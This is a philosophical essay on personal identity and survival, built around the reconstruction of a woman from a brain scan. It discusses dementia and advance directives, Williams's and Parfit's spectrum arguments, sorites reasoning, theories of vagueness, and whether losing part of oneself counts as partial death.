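The question of how much psychological connection is enough for survival already matters in medicine. Advance directives set out the treatment people would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Rebecca Dresser has argued that the personality changes of dementia can produce a new person, and that the earlier person has no authority to write a directive for somebody else.

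In *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988), Allen Buchanan defends a low threshold, mostly for practical reasons. Promises, contracts, legal liability, praise and blame all assume that people survive large psychological changes. With a high threshold, a debt might lapse when the debtor's character changed, and a criminal who had changed enough could no longer be punished for the crime. Buchanan thinks we have good reason to keep these practices, and therefore to accept that a person can survive with very little psychological continuity.

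He adds what he calls a compromise position. If dementia has destroyed so much that even a low threshold is not met, it has also destroyed some of what a being needs to be a person. There is then no new person whose life must be weighed against the earlier person's wishes.

There is little evidence on how much dementia changes personality. DeMarco and Lipuma (2016), in *Dementia, Advance Directives, and Discontinuity of Personality*, reviewed the studies and found that they did not support Dresser's claim. They also called the evidence weak because the samples were small and the researchers meant different things by identity.

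Buchanan's practical reasons apply fairly well to reconstruction. If a modest loss ended a person, someone deep in debt could escape the debt by paying for a bad reconstruction. But a court could hold the rebuilt translator to her contracts without deciding whether she is the original, much as an estate can owe money after a death. Buchanan's reasons therefore show that we would want to treat her as the same person, but they don't establish that she is.

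Buchanan's compromise does not work for reconstruction. Dementia destroys much of a person and replaces little of it, so by the time hardly anything of the earlier person is left, there may be no other person whose interests could conflict with hers. But a rebuilder could keep 5 percent of the translator, invent the rest, and produce a healthy, articulate woman with plans of her own. She would clearly be a person, so the conflict Buchanan hoped to avoid would return.

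Ordinary judgments may be even more lenient than his. De Freitas and Rips describe an experiment by Finlay and Starmans (2022) about Tom, a man with brain damage who receives brain tissue from a dead donor. Most participants agreed that Tom's identity had changed when the donor's tissue made up 100 percent of his brain, but not when it made up 75 percent. That suggests a threshold far below half, but for original brain tissue, not psychological connection. Tom also kept his body throughout, and a participant could have thought that this was enough to preserve his identity until none of his original brain remained.

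### Which traits count most

More ranks memory as the least important kind of psychological connection. He imagines acquiring Winston Churchill's memories of the war while remaining timid, indecisive and bored by politics. A small part of Churchill would have survived in him, but he would still be himself. He also thinks he would survive losing all his own memories if enough of his other characteristics stayed.

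Ordinary beliefs rank just above memory, because most of them affect little else. Someone who changes their mind about which comedian is cleverest otherwise stays much the same. Dispositions such as cheerfulness or suspicion last longer and tend to reinforce themselves. A suspicious woman puts other people on their guard, which confirms her suspicions. Abilities matter a lot in the short term but less over decades, since people lose old skills and learn new ones to suit their plans.

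Values and projects are at the top. More borrows a test from the philosopher Stephen White to separate values from other desires. Suppose you had a pill that let you add, remove, strengthen or weaken any of the desires you have for their own sake. You could judge each desire only by your other desires. An alcoholic's strongest desire may be to drink, but he would remove it if it conflicted with his wishes to be healthy, keep his job and stay close to his family. Values are the desires that would remain and that many other desires support, together with firm commitments. By this test, losing a strong craving may change a person less than losing a loyalty they feel less intensely.

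The ranking is plausible as an account of what explains an adult's conduct over many years, but it works less well as a test of survival. More says that most children have no long-term projects of the kind he means, yet a seven-year-old can survive an operation or fail to. The Churchill example also adds memories to an otherwise intact personality, so it shows that memories are not enough to make someone Churchill, but not how much a person loses when she loses her own memories.

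Experiments have often found that ordinary people treat moral character as the most important part of identity. *One—But Not the Same* summarises a 2014 study by Strohminger and Nichols, which found that a decline in someone's moral character affected judgments of identity more than the loss of their memories or desires. In 2015 they published a study of 248 people whose relatives had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly attacks movement. Participants saw the greatest loss of identity in relatives with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and the least in those with ALS. Memory loss had no measurable effect on how much identity they thought had been lost.

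Other results favour memory. Urminsky and Bartels, in *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, cite two earlier sets of experiments in which people saw more continuity when someone's memories of their own life survived. They also describe work by Chen and colleagues (2016), who asked people about changes to themselves and found that no one kind of trait consistently mattered most. People saw a change as more disruptive when they thought the trait caused many of their other traits, so one person might regard kindness as central and another might regard memory that way.

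The weight people give to morality may have a social explanation. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that the more people expected a change in themselves to affect their relationships, the more they thought it would change who they were. If so, the results partly measure how much people value their ties to others. The translator had good reason to care whether the woman who woke up would still be kind to her sister, but the translator's survival may not depend on it.

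A more basic criticism is that participants may not have been answering a question about survival. In *Nothing Personal*, Starmans and Bloom (2018) argue that many of these experiments don't distinguish being similar from being the same individual. In four later studies with 2,446 participants, researchers used simple examples about objects to explain these two meanings of "same", then asked which one applied to people who had changed. They concluded that the earlier answers were best understood as judgments of similarity.

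This criticism seems to me right about the dementia study in particular.

 

A woman who says her husband is no longer the same person still regards him as her husband. Her report is good evidence of how much he has changed, and it may help a rebuilder choose weights for measuring fidelity. It doesn't show that he has ceased to exist or how much more he would have to change before he did.

### Amnesia and Phineas Gage

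In 1985 a viral infection of the brain left the English musician Clive Wearing with one of the most severe cases of amnesia on record. He could remember a new experience for only seconds and had lost most of his memories of events in his earlier life. He still loved his wife and greeted her with delight whenever she came into the room, and he could still play the piano and conduct.

If personal identity depended only on remembering experiences, a new man would have replaced Wearing every minute or so. Hardly anyone believes this, and psychological theories can avoid that conclusion by counting more than memory. Parfit notes that most people with amnesia keep their general knowledge and skills, and he allows that other continuities may be important enough to preserve a person even when memory is entirely gone.

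Wearing kept his character when he lost his memory, which may explain why he survived. But he also kept his body and most of his brain, and someone who thinks that persons are organisms would say that these kept him alive. His case can't show which explanation is right. The second wouldn't apply to someone scanned and rebuilt in a new body, so Wearing's case offers the translator less reassurance than it would offer a patient with brain damage.

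Zeleznikow-Johnston, one of the researchers behind the preservation surveys, thinks that severe enough brain damage can leave a different person. In an interview on Clearer Thinking's *Should we try to live forever?* (2025), he says that death is the loss of personal identity, in which he includes memories, personality, goals and consciousness. He considers someone with a concussion clearly the same person afterwards, but thinks one can argue that whoever remains after extreme damage is not. He adds that personality is usually quite stable from childhood on, and that some injuries change it far more than an ordinary life would.

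His example is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century American railway worker. An accident drove an iron rod through the front left part of Gage's brain, and within days he was walking again. Some people who knew him said he was no longer Gage. The reported changes were in his character, especially his conscientiousness, so his case is roughly the reverse of Wearing's.

How much Gage changed, and for how long, is in dispute. Most of the evidence comes from the doctor who treated him, and there are records of Gage later holding down a job. Zeleznikow-Johnston, who says he is no expert on the case, thinks there is a fair amount of evidence for significant changes in the short to medium term. If Gage recovered much of his old character, anyone who thinks the accident killed him has to explain who recovered. They could say that the original Gage came back after an absence, or that a new man gradually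 became more like him. It is simpler to suppose that Gage was there all along but behaved very differently for a time.

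## The sorites argument against any exact threshold

Parfit and Nozick both allow that a person can lose a good deal and survive, and neither gives the exact point at which survival ends. A sorites argument seems to show there is no such point. It moves from a clear case to its opposite by steps too small to matter. In the original version, one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), philosophers usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. Its name comes from the Greek word for heap.

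### Williams's two stories

Bernard Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, applied similar reasoning to personal identity by telling one story in two ways. In the first version, A and B enter a machine that swaps the information in their brains. Someone wakes in B's body with A's memories and character, and someone wakes in A's body with B's. Before the swap, the experimenter says he will give $100,000 to one of the people who wake up and torture the other, and he asks A and B to choose selfishly who gets which.

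Suppose A asks for the money to go to the person in B's body, but the experimenter tortures that person instead. The victim will remember making the choice and will complain that the experimenter ignored it. This suggests that the victim is A and that A and B have swapped bodies. If A had hoped the machine would cure a chronic anxiety, the person in B's body would report still having it, which also suggests that this person is A.

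In the second telling, a captor says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that he will first make you forget this conversation, then that he will make you forget everything else, then that he will give you false memories, and finally that he will copy these from the brain of another living person. Williams thinks that none of this would comfort you, and that you would dread losing your mind as well as the torture. Yet the captor has described only what happens to A's body in the first story.

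Williams then lists six things that might happen to A before the torture, to see where A could drop out:

1. A loses all memory.
2. A loses all memory and undergoes some changes of character.
3. A's character changes, and A acquires false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. The new character and memories fit B.
5. They come from B's brain, and B is left as before.
6. They come from B's brain, and B receives A's in exchange.

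A plainly has reason to fear the pain in the first case, and no later step seems to remove that reason. Between the fifth case and the sixth, nothing changes for the person in A's body. Anyone who thinks that A has moved to B's body in the sixth case must say that the person in A's body is no longer A. They must then say the same about the fifth case, where an exactly similar person has A's body. Nobody else in the fifth case has a better claim to be A, so on this view A has ceased to exist, and it is hard to say in which of the earlier cases this first happened.

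The choice of torture matters because physical pain hardly depends on character or belief, so changing these does little to make it less terrible. By contrast, if someone said that you would be on a mountain tomorrow but cured of your fear of heights, you would have less reason to be afraid. Williams was not sure what to conclude, but he tentatively advised A to have the pain inflicted on the person in B's body. This amounts to betting that people stay with their bodies, and he admitted that it would be risky.

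### Parfit's three spectra

Parfit replaced Williams's six cases with a long series in which each case differs only slightly from the next. In his psychological spectrum, a surgeon can flip any number of switches in a patient's brain. The first few remove some memories, add a few apparent memories of Napoleon's life and make the patient more bad-tempered. If the surgeon flips them all, the patient becomes wholly like Napoleon. It is hard to believe any single switch could make the difference between life and death, so the patient seems to survive even the last case. If so, survival does not require psychological continuity.

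The physical spectrum varies the body while keeping the mind the same. Surgeons replace 1, 50 or 99 percent of the patient's cells with exact duplicates. At the far end, they destroy the whole body and build a replica from new matter. In every case, the person who wakes up has the patient's memories and character, and the same reasoning now suggests that survival does not require physical continuity.

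The University of Notre Dame lecture slides *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading* point out that each spectrum is awkward for a different theory. Someone who thinks that persons are material things can say that the patient survives every case on the psychological spectrum, but on the physical spectrum has to accept either a sharp cut-off or a range of cases where there is no answer to whether the patient survives. The reverse is true for someone who holds a psychological theory.

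On the combined spectrum, no theory of either kind can say that the patient always survives. The surgeons replace the patient's cells with different ones, using a record of Greta Garbo's body and brain at the age of thirty. After a small operation, the patient has a few of Garbo's memories and has begun to enjoy acting. At the far end, the surgeons have destroyed the patient and made a replica of Garbo, so the patient is clearly dead. Parfit concludes that there is either a sharp line somewhere on the spectrum or a middle region where the question has no answer, and he finds the second much easier to believe.

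Carrying out the operations would not reveal an exact threshold. On the physical spectrum, everyone who woke up would be inclined to believe they were the patient, whether or not they were. On the combined spectrum, someone would be the first to deny being the patient, but Parfit sees no reason to trust that person's opinion.

### The argument applied to reconstruction

The translator's case needs its own version, because even a perfect rebuild in a new body is already at the far end of the physical spectrum. Suppose again that she has 10,000 psychological features. The company also has a record of a harbour pilot, and it can replace any number of her features with his. Reconstruction 0 is exact. Reconstruction 1 has one of the pilot's features in place of one of hers, and reconstruction 10,000 has his whole mind and none of hers. These are alternatives, and the company will carry out only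 one of them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The translator would survive reconstruction 0.
2. For any number n below 10,000, if she would survive reconstruction n, she would survive reconstruction n + 1.
3. Therefore she would survive reconstruction 10,000.
4. But she would not survive reconstruction 10,000.

The third line follows from the first two by simple logic, but it contradicts the fourth. Hardly anyone would reject the fourth line, since the person who wakes up has nothing of her body or mind.

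The obvious response is to reject the second line, but in ordinary logic this surprisingly implies an exact threshold. If there are reconstructions that she would not survive, one of them has the lowest number. By the first line, that number is not 0, so she would survive the reconstruction just before it. The two differ by a single feature, which might be her memory of a bus timetable.

The argument also works in reverse. She would not survive reconstruction 10,000, and restoring one feature never turns death into survival, so she would not survive reconstruction 0. The reasoning that people can survive any loss because no single loss is fatal would therefore equally prove that they can't survive a perfect reconstruction.

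A commenter on *Vague Identities* (2005), a blog post about Parfit's spectrum, objects that small steps sometimes make a large difference. If someone keeps adding sand to a pile, one grain will eventually make the slope slip. Nobody can predict which grain, but the point where it slips isn't arbitrary.

This is a fair warning about brains, where a small injury might set off a general collapse. But the patient would then have lost far more than one feature. Neighbouring reconstructions in the translator's series differ by only one feature in their final results, so the series has no equivalent of the slip. Some of the reconstructions may be impossible to build, since memories and traits depend on each other, but a few gaps in the series would not reveal an exact threshold.

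### A boundary that nobody can find

The philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts that a single step can make the difference, which would make the second line of the argument false. On his view, called epistemicism, vague words have sharp boundaries, and vagueness is our ignorance of where they are. The way people use a word determines its boundary, but nobody can know every detail of that use or exactly how it does so.

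Williamson also explains why nobody could find the line. A person can know, rather than correctly guess, that the translator would survive reconstruction n only if there is a margin for error, meaning that the translator would also survive reconstruction n + 1. Suppose the last reconstruction she would survive is number 6,212. Because she would not survive 6,213, nobody can know that she would survive 6,212, even though she would.

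The great advantage of this view is that it requires no change to ordinary logic, since every statement about her survival is either true or false. But even its defenders admit that it is hard to believe. It is even harder to believe about death than about baldness. If the way people use words fixes the boundary, slightly different usage could have put it at 6,300. Reconstruction 6,250 would then have counted as survival, even though what happened to her would have been exactly the same.

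The Notre Dame slides give another objection to a sharp cut-off on the combined spectrum. If there were one, it would make sense to care enormously about which of two almost identical operations you had, because you would survive only one of them. But it would never be rational to care that much about so small a difference. An epistemicist can consistently answer that the boundary exists but is not worth caring about. They would then be accepting Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters, and the translator would have no reason to want to know where the line is.

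### A boundary that depends on a soul

The line would matter if something important happened there. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that a person has an indivisible soul, which is either present or absent. Pomona College's class notes, *Parfit's combined spectrum*, explain how someone could reach this view by combining Williams and Parfit. Williams makes it hard to accept that survival could be indeterminate, and Parfit makes it hard to see how a body and a mind alone could supply a sharp answer. Together, these make it tempting to conclude that a person is more than body and mind.

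Imagination gives this view some support. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, adds a story in which your captor says you will wake tomorrow in a strange body, with your mind intact, and he will torture you there. This story is as easy to follow and as frightening as Williams's, yet the machine does the same thing to the two bodies and brains in both. If both stories are possible, the physical and psychological facts don't determine where you end up. Ninan concludes that imagining the case from the inside supports what Parfit calls the simple view, on which identity is independent of bodily and psychological continuity. But Ninan does not claim that the simple view is true, and the fact that you can follow a story about "you" is weak evidence that it could happen to you.

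Parfit thought there could have been good evidence for souls, for example if brain damage had always either left people essentially unchanged or replaced them with someone completely different. In fact, damage can weaken psychological connections by any amount. Someone could still believe in an undetectable soul, but then, as Locke and Kant saw, one soul could replace another and inherit its memories without anyone noticing.

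A soul of this kind would give the translator a sharp boundary but would not show the company how faithful a reconstruction must be. Some dualists might say that the soul departs once the mind has changed enough. They would need to explain why changing one more feature makes it leave, and whether the person who wakes up gets a new soul.

### No answer in the middle

Parfit replies by comparing cases in the middle of the combined spectrum to a club that stops meeting and later starts again. In his view, once you know which cells the surgeons replaced and which memories remain, whether the patient survives is an empty question, because there is nothing left to find out.

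Philosophers who want to keep most of ordinary logic often develop this idea through supervaluationism. They consider every acceptable way of making a vague word precise. A statement is true if it comes out true on all of them, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose any whole number from 3,000 to 7,000 is an acceptable limit on how many of the translator's features the company can replace if she is to survive. She then survives reconstruction 1,000 and does not survive reconstruction 9,000. There is no fact about reconstruction 5,000, because some acceptable limits count it as survival and others do not.

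This also explains why the second line of the argument is tempting. Each single step, such as the one from 4,999 to 5,000, holds on at least 4,000 of the 4,001 thresholds. But the claim that every step holds is false on all of them, because on each threshold she survives one reconstruction but not the next.

Supervaluationism oddly implies that there is a last reconstruction she would survive, even though it isn't true of any particular reconstruction that it is the last. The example also has sharp lines at 3,000 and 7,000, where acceptable thresholds begin and end, and these are no easier to justify than a single line at 5,000. Supervaluationists can reply that "acceptable" is vague too, but then they have to explain that vagueness as well.

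Williams raised a more personal difficulty. If there is no fact about whether you will be the person in pain, neither fear nor relief seems right, because it will never turn out that the person is you or that it isn't. When you know that someone will hurt one person in your group of five, you feel some fear and some hope because it will turn out one way or the other. When you fear some nameless horror, you at least know that it will happen to you. Mixed feelings don't fit either. You might have them about a treasured object that had changed so much that you weren't sure it was the same one, but the object is clearly something other than you.

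The class notes in Pomona College's *The Combined Spectrum* (2023) turn this into an argument. If it were indeterminate whether I am a certain person, Q, who sees a white room, it would also be indeterminate whether I see the room. But that can't be indeterminate, so it can't be indeterminate whether I am Q.

Parfit could deny that this is impossible. Q definitely has a clear experience of seeing the room. The only question without an answer is whether Q is the person who was worrying beforehand. This seems a good reply to the argument, but it leaves open what the worried person should feel.

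*Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* (J. Robert G. Williams, 2014) shows that philosophers can agree about the acceptable ways of making a word precise and still disagree about how confident to be. The translator survives reconstruction 4,600 on about 60 percent of the thresholds above. On one version of the theory, she should have no confidence that she will survive it. On a second she should be certain that she will, on a third she should be 60 percent confident, and on a fourth it is indeterminate how confident she should be. A philosopher who tells her only that the question has no answer therefore leaves out how confident she should be, which is what she would most want to know.

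### Survival by degrees

The version that recommends 60 percent confidence treats truth as a matter of degree, an idea David Lewis applied to persons. He thought of a person as a series of momentary stages that are all connected strongly enough. He called the minimum strength the boundary number, and no single boundary number is the right one. A claim that two stages belong to the same person is true to the extent that it holds across the acceptable boundary numbers.

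Lewis wanted to show that someone could care about identity and also, as Parfit recommended, care about a future person in proportion to how strongly the two are connected. Robert Williams argues that these concerns are compatible only if the person's confidence that they will survive also matches the degree to which it is true that they will.

This reply is attractive because no single step makes a large difference. Reconstruction 4,601 is very slightly worse than 4,600, and the claim that the translator survives it is very slightly less true. But "true to degree 0.6" does not mean that 60 percent of her wakes up. If the rebuilt woman is in agony, she is wholly in agony, and Parfit grants that most people can't make sense of the idea that someone fully conscious of pain is partly them. On Lewis's view, the number measures how many acceptable boundaries count the woman as the translator,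 not how much of the pain would be hers.

The numbers are also hard to justify, because a single scale from 0 to 1 forces a ranking of any two reconstructions, even when there may be no fact about which is closer to survival. For example, one reconstruction might keep the translator's memories and lose her character, and another might do the reverse. Similarly, there may be no fact about which of two reddish patches is redder when one is brighter and the other has a purer hue.

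### Stopping the argument at the start

Someone who thinks an exact rebuild is only a copy can reject the first line. On this view, the translator dies in reconstruction 0 and in all the others, so there is no threshold to look for. Those who identify a person with a living body or a particular brain can give this reply, which needs no special theory of vagueness.

But a similar problem returns when a surgeon repairs the original brain instead of scanning it. Replacing one cell with a duplicate surely does not kill the patient. On this view, replacing all of them at once does, because that amounts to the exact rebuild. The whole physical spectrum lies between these two cases. A defender might say that only one crucial part of the brain matters, but surgeons could replace 10 percent of that part, or 60 percent. Rejecting the first line therefore removes the threshold for scanned people but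 not for repaired brains.

Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler argued in 1979 that some sorites arguments are sound, such as the argument that there are no heaps because one grain is not a heap and adding a grain never makes one. Unger applied the same reasoning to persons and concluded that there are none, including himself. They could not accept every sorites argument, because the version that starts from a million grains leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. They avoided the contradiction by denying that a million grains are a heap.

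Unger's denial that persons exist preserves ordinary logic and avoids arbitrary lines, but it requires giving up a great deal. If there are no persons, the translator did not die when her brain stopped, because she had never existed. The company would still have to choose between a reconstruction with nearly all her features and one with nearly all the pilot's, and her sister would still care which it chose. Unger would have to describe that choice without referring to persons, and he would again face the question of how many features are enough.

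Philosophers who accept the first line and don't believe in souls mainly disagree about whether there is an exact boundary that we can't know or whether the middle cases have no answer. Parfit's view, that they have no answer, seems more plausible for survival, because it doesn't make the translator's life depend on a boundary set at 6,212 by how people use words. But on either view, better scanners or a larger study couldn't discover an exact threshold.

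### Why similarity alone cannot define identity

Even if someone found an exact threshold, it could not define identity by itself. Identity is transitive, so if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Being similar enough is not transitive, because A can be similar enough to B, and B to C, without A being similar enough to C.

Suppose the rule is that a rebuilt person is the same person as the original if they differ in no more than 800 of 10,000 features, and a different person otherwise. The company rebuilds the translator with 800 changes, and later rebuilds the result with 800 different ones. By the rule, the translator is the same person as the first rebuilt woman, who is the same person as the second. But the translator differs from the second in 1,600 features, so by the same rule they are different people. Any rule that allows some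 number of differences, however small, has this problem when two sets of changes add up to more than that number.

Reid made this objection to Locke's memory theory with his story of a general who had forgotten his boyhood. The general remembers his life as an officer, and the officer remembered his life as a boy. If remembering someone's experiences makes you that person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general is the boy. But the general remembers nothing of the boy's life, so the theory also implies that he is not the boy. Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, points out that George Berkeley published a more abstract case of the same kind in 1732, more than fifty years before Reid.

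Psychological theorists usually reply that psychological continuity is made up of chains of links. The Notre Dame slides compare this to the way "ancestor" extends "parent". Your grandmother's mother is not your parent, but she is your ancestor, and any ancestor of your ancestor is also yours. Similarly, if one chain links A to B and another links B to C, together they link A to C.

Chains of memory create their own difficulties. In one variation on Reid's case, the old general remembers being a boy but remembers nothing from the capture of the flag onwards. If every link must run forward in time, no chain of memories leads from the officer to the general. Parfit describes certain sleeping pills with a similar effect. Someone who takes one stays awake for an hour and by morning has forgotten the second half of that hour. Gustafsson argues that, if only forward chains of memory matter, someone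 near the end of that hour should be as upset to learn that he has taken such a pill as to learn that he has taken a fatal poison, which is absurd.

A company that restored people from old scans would produce the same pattern. Suppose it scanned the translator at fifty, lost her brain when she died at sixty, and rebuilt her from the scan. The rebuilt woman's memories and traits come from the translator at fifty, so no forward chain connects the translator's last ten years to her. Letting the chain go back to the scan and then forward again would connect the woman of sixty to the rebuilt woman. But it would also connect two women rebuilt from the same scan, even if they lived at the same time and never met. Gustafsson raises the same difficulty for the two people produced by dividing a brain.

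A chain can also connect a person to someone almost completely unlike her, as in the translator's ten rebuildings. Lewis's example is Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. His memories and character change so slowly that he is always strongly connected to himself the day before, but by the end he has nothing in common with the young man he was. A theory based on chains treats the whole life as one person's. Lewis thought that direct connections matter too, and supposed for illustration that they end after 137 years. On his account, each 137-year stretch is then a different person. There are infinitely many of these people, since one can begin at any moment. They overlap, so many of them share Methuselah's body at any given time.

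Few people would count persons in this way, but Lewis's account makes the choice clear. Requiring direct similarity splits a long life into many overlapping people, while relying on chains allows any amount of change as long as it is gradual. A company that rebuilt the translator many times could limit how far she drifted by comparing each new version with the first record of her rather than with the previous version, but this would not show which of the rebuilt women was her.

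### Drawing a line anyway

A vague boundary still leaves clear cases. Nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but a man with no hair is bald. If the translator could survive an exact rebuild, she could also survive one that got her memory of a single bus timetable wrong, but not one that produced the harbour pilot instead. A rebuilder who wipes out nearly everything can't use the vagueness of the boundary as an excuse.

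A company can also set a precise limit without claiming to have discovered one. The philosopher Diana Raffman argues that a vague word has many permissible stopping places, each of them arbitrary. Going through ballerinas from oldest to youngest, one speaker might stop calling them "old" at 33 and another at 32, and neither would be making a mistake. A company could likewise set its tolerance, the largest difference its rule allows, at 500 wrong features. It could give a good reason for staying far below 3,000, but not for choosing 500 over 501.

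Such a line has limited authority. Williams observes that lawyers can simply decide who owns property that has changed beyond recognition, but that no such decision can determine whether someone should fear tomorrow's pain. Parfit similarly argues that if we choose where to draw a line on the combined spectrum, it would be irrational to treat the last case before it as being as good as ordinary survival and the next as being as bad as death.

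The line would still be useful to the company, because standards can slip by small steps too. If it accepts a client with 500 errors, it is hard to turn away one with 501, then one with 502. After several thousand exceptions, each harmless on its own, the company would be creating different people instead of reconstructing its clients. A fixed limit lets the staff refuse the client with 501 errors, even though they know that the extra error makes no important difference. The refusal may do her little harm if she can stay in cold storage until the technology improves, but she could lose her only chance if her record is deteriorating.

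## Whether losing part of a person is partly death

The translator loses almost nothing if her reconstruction gets one bus timetable wrong, but she loses a great deal if it keeps only 70 percent of her. There are at least three ways to work out how much she loses.

Suppose a woman is reconstructed with 30 percent of her psychological connections missing. On a threshold account, she survives if the reconstruction keeps enough of her, and the missing 30 percent is an injury, like amnesia after an accident. Otherwise she is dead, and the parts of her that remain do her no good. On a proportional account, the loss is 30 percent as bad as dying. On a future-based account, how bad the loss is depends on what sort of life the rebuilt woman can have from then on, so large gaps may matter little if she can still work, learn and make friends.

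### A certain 70 percent or a 70 percent chance

Suppose the company gives the translator a choice before she dies. Option A is certain to keep 70 percent of her. Option B has a 70 percent chance of a perfect rebuild and a 30 percent chance of producing nobody. Let a perfect rebuild be worth 1 to her and death 0.

On the proportional account, A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so she has no reason to prefer either. With a threshold of 50 percent, she survives A, so A is worth 1 and B is still worth 0.7. With a threshold of 80 percent, A is worth 0 and she should choose B. These figures leave out the injury in A, but with the 50 percent threshold, the injury would have to lower A's value by more than 0.3 to make B the better choice.

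The proportional account values both A and B at 0.7, but for different reasons. Parfit (1984) observes that all plausible theories of self-interest let people discount a future benefit for uncertainty, which justifies the figure for B. A involves no uncertainty, so to value it at 0.7, the translator has to believe that she has 70 percent as much reason to care about a woman with 70 percent of her connections.

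The difference is easier to see with a hundred clients. If they all choose B, about seventy wake up whole and thirty never wake. If they all choose A, everyone wakes up with 30 percent missing. These losses are equal under the proportional account. Many people would think thirty deaths are worse than a hundred injuries, though they might hesitate if the missing 30 percent included all the clients' memories of their children.

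Someone who believes in a threshold but has no idea where it is could also arrive at 0.7. If she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, she gives herself a 70 percent chance of surviving A. But if she is sure it is between 50 and 90 percent, and thinks it equally likely to be anywhere in that range, her chance is only 50 percent, and she should choose B.

### McMahan's time-relative interests

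The philosopher Jeff McMahan developed the best-known version of proportional concern. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, he follows Parfit in basing people's concern for their own future on relations that come in degrees: psychological connections, psychological continuity, and continuity of the capacity for consciousness. On his account, the strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be and how strongly these relations connect the person now to the person who will receive it. This differs from the usual assumption that people should care equally about every part of their future because all of it will be theirs.

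The simplest way to combine the value of future years with the strength of the psychological connection to them is to multiply the two, so that a good year at a connection strength of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a year. McMahan uses the account to explain why a young adult's death seems a greater misfortune than a fetus's. The fetus loses more years, but it has almost no psychological links to the person who would have lived them.

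Greene and Sullivan, in *What Matters in Psychological Continuity?*, discuss a case from McMahan that resembles a very lossy reconstruction. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more years, but it would erase all memory of your past and radically change your personality. McMahan expects most people to be at least sceptical about taking it, even if the life after treatment would be better as a whole.

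If all the years are equally good, refusing the treatment is worth at most five years at nearly full strength of connection, and accepting it is worth sixty years at some lower strength. Accepting is better if that lower strength is above one-twelfth, or about 8 percent. People who refuse may therefore think that hardly any connection would remain. But they may instead think that the treatment would kill them, so a threshold account explains their reluctance just as well.

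Greene and Sullivan suspect that the illness in the story distorts people's answers. They describe an eighteen-year-old from a working-class family who wins a full scholarship to an elite university far away. Going there will permanently change the student's personality, desires and values, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between going and dying. Psychologists have found that people tend to see changes for the better as part of who they really are and to disown changes for the worse.

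The two cases are less alike than Greene and Sullivan suggest, because the student will still remember home. But their warning applies to reconstruction. Losing 30 percent of oneself is a change for the worse, and people may feel it is closer to death than an equally large change they would welcome.

McMahan wouldn't extend this concern to people rebuilt from scans. He counts two mental states as connected only if they belong to the same functioning brain matter, so he would have no self-interested reason to care about the future of an exact replica of himself. If the company rebuilds the translator in a new brain, both of her options are worth 0 on his account. A proportional account that covers scanned people has to allow connections between mental states to have unusual causes, as Parfit's does.

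### Neglecting one's own old age

One objection is that proportional concern would excuse people who neglect their own old age. Suppose the translator, at thirty, is only a third as strongly connected to herself at eighty as to herself tomorrow. She should then give $300 worth of comfort at eighty the same weight as $100 worth tomorrow. She could smoke, save nothing for retirement and say she had no strong reason to do otherwise.

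Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, argues that Parfit conflates two ways in which connectedness might matter. People badly want to keep their memories and character, which is why many fear Alzheimer's disease. But it doesn't follow that they should care less about themselves after the disease takes these away. If you learned that someone would torture you after you developed Alzheimer's, you would be just as horrified as if you had stayed well. Steuwer compares this to parents, who want their children to be happy and successful but don't love them less if they are not.

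Proportional concern also has odd results for people who improve. Becoming a better person through effort leaves you less connected to your earlier self, so you would have less reason to care about the person who benefits from the effort. The philosopher David Shoemaker replies that the intention to improve is itself a strong connection between the earlier and later selves. Steuwer answers with the example of someone who chooses to have a child and becomes more responsible as a result, without having intended to. That person still had no reason to care less about the parent they became.

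The torture example is weaker evidence than it looks because, as in Williams's story, people can dread pain whatever happens to their minds first. McMahan thinks this fear would be rational even if your whole psychology had just been erased, as long as your brain remained conscious throughout. But he thinks continuity of consciousness alone gives people much less reason, if any, to care about future benefits. So someone could dread the torture as much as Steuwer expects and still care less about a comfortable old age.

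The objection also leaves out the interests the translator will have when she is old. At eighty she will want to be warm and fed as strongly as anyone does. McMahan makes a similar point about prenatal injuries, which can frustrate strong interests that the person will have later even if the fetus has almost none. So if the young translator spends everything, she harms someone with a full claim to consideration. Parfit thought that great imprudence could be morally wrong for this kind of reason. This is a good answer to the charge that proportional concern excuses neglect, although it makes saving for old age more like a duty to someone else than ordinary prudence.

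A rebuilt woman with only 30 percent of the original's features would still have the same full claim to care, so the company couldn't give her 30 percent of the usual amount. But she will have an interest in that care only if she wakes up, so it doesn't help the translator decide beforehand how much waking up as that woman would be worth.

Steuwer proposes basing concern on psychological continuity, which he treats as either present or absent. He considers grading continuity by the weakest link in the chain but rejects this because a single moment would then count for too much. In reconstruction, for example, a woman rebuilt five times, keeping 75 percent of her features each time, would have a stronger weakest link than a woman rebuilt once at 70 percent. But if the losses fell evenly, the first woman would keep only about 24 percent of the original's features. Treating continuity as all-or-nothing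 avoids this result but brings back a threshold, because each link must still be strong enough.

### Can a tiny difference be worth a whole life?

One objection to a sharp cut-off on the combined spectrum is that nobody should care enormously about a tiny difference. This objection applies equally to threshold accounts of value.

This is false as a general claim about loss. A safe's owner who forgets one digit of the combination may be no better off than if he had forgotten the whole combination. Some of the translator's features may work similarly. Losing the ability to follow speech could ruin more of her life than losing a thousand names.

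The claim is much more convincing when the last feature the translator loses is something like knowing the bus timetable, because she surely shouldn't give up everything she owns to keep that.

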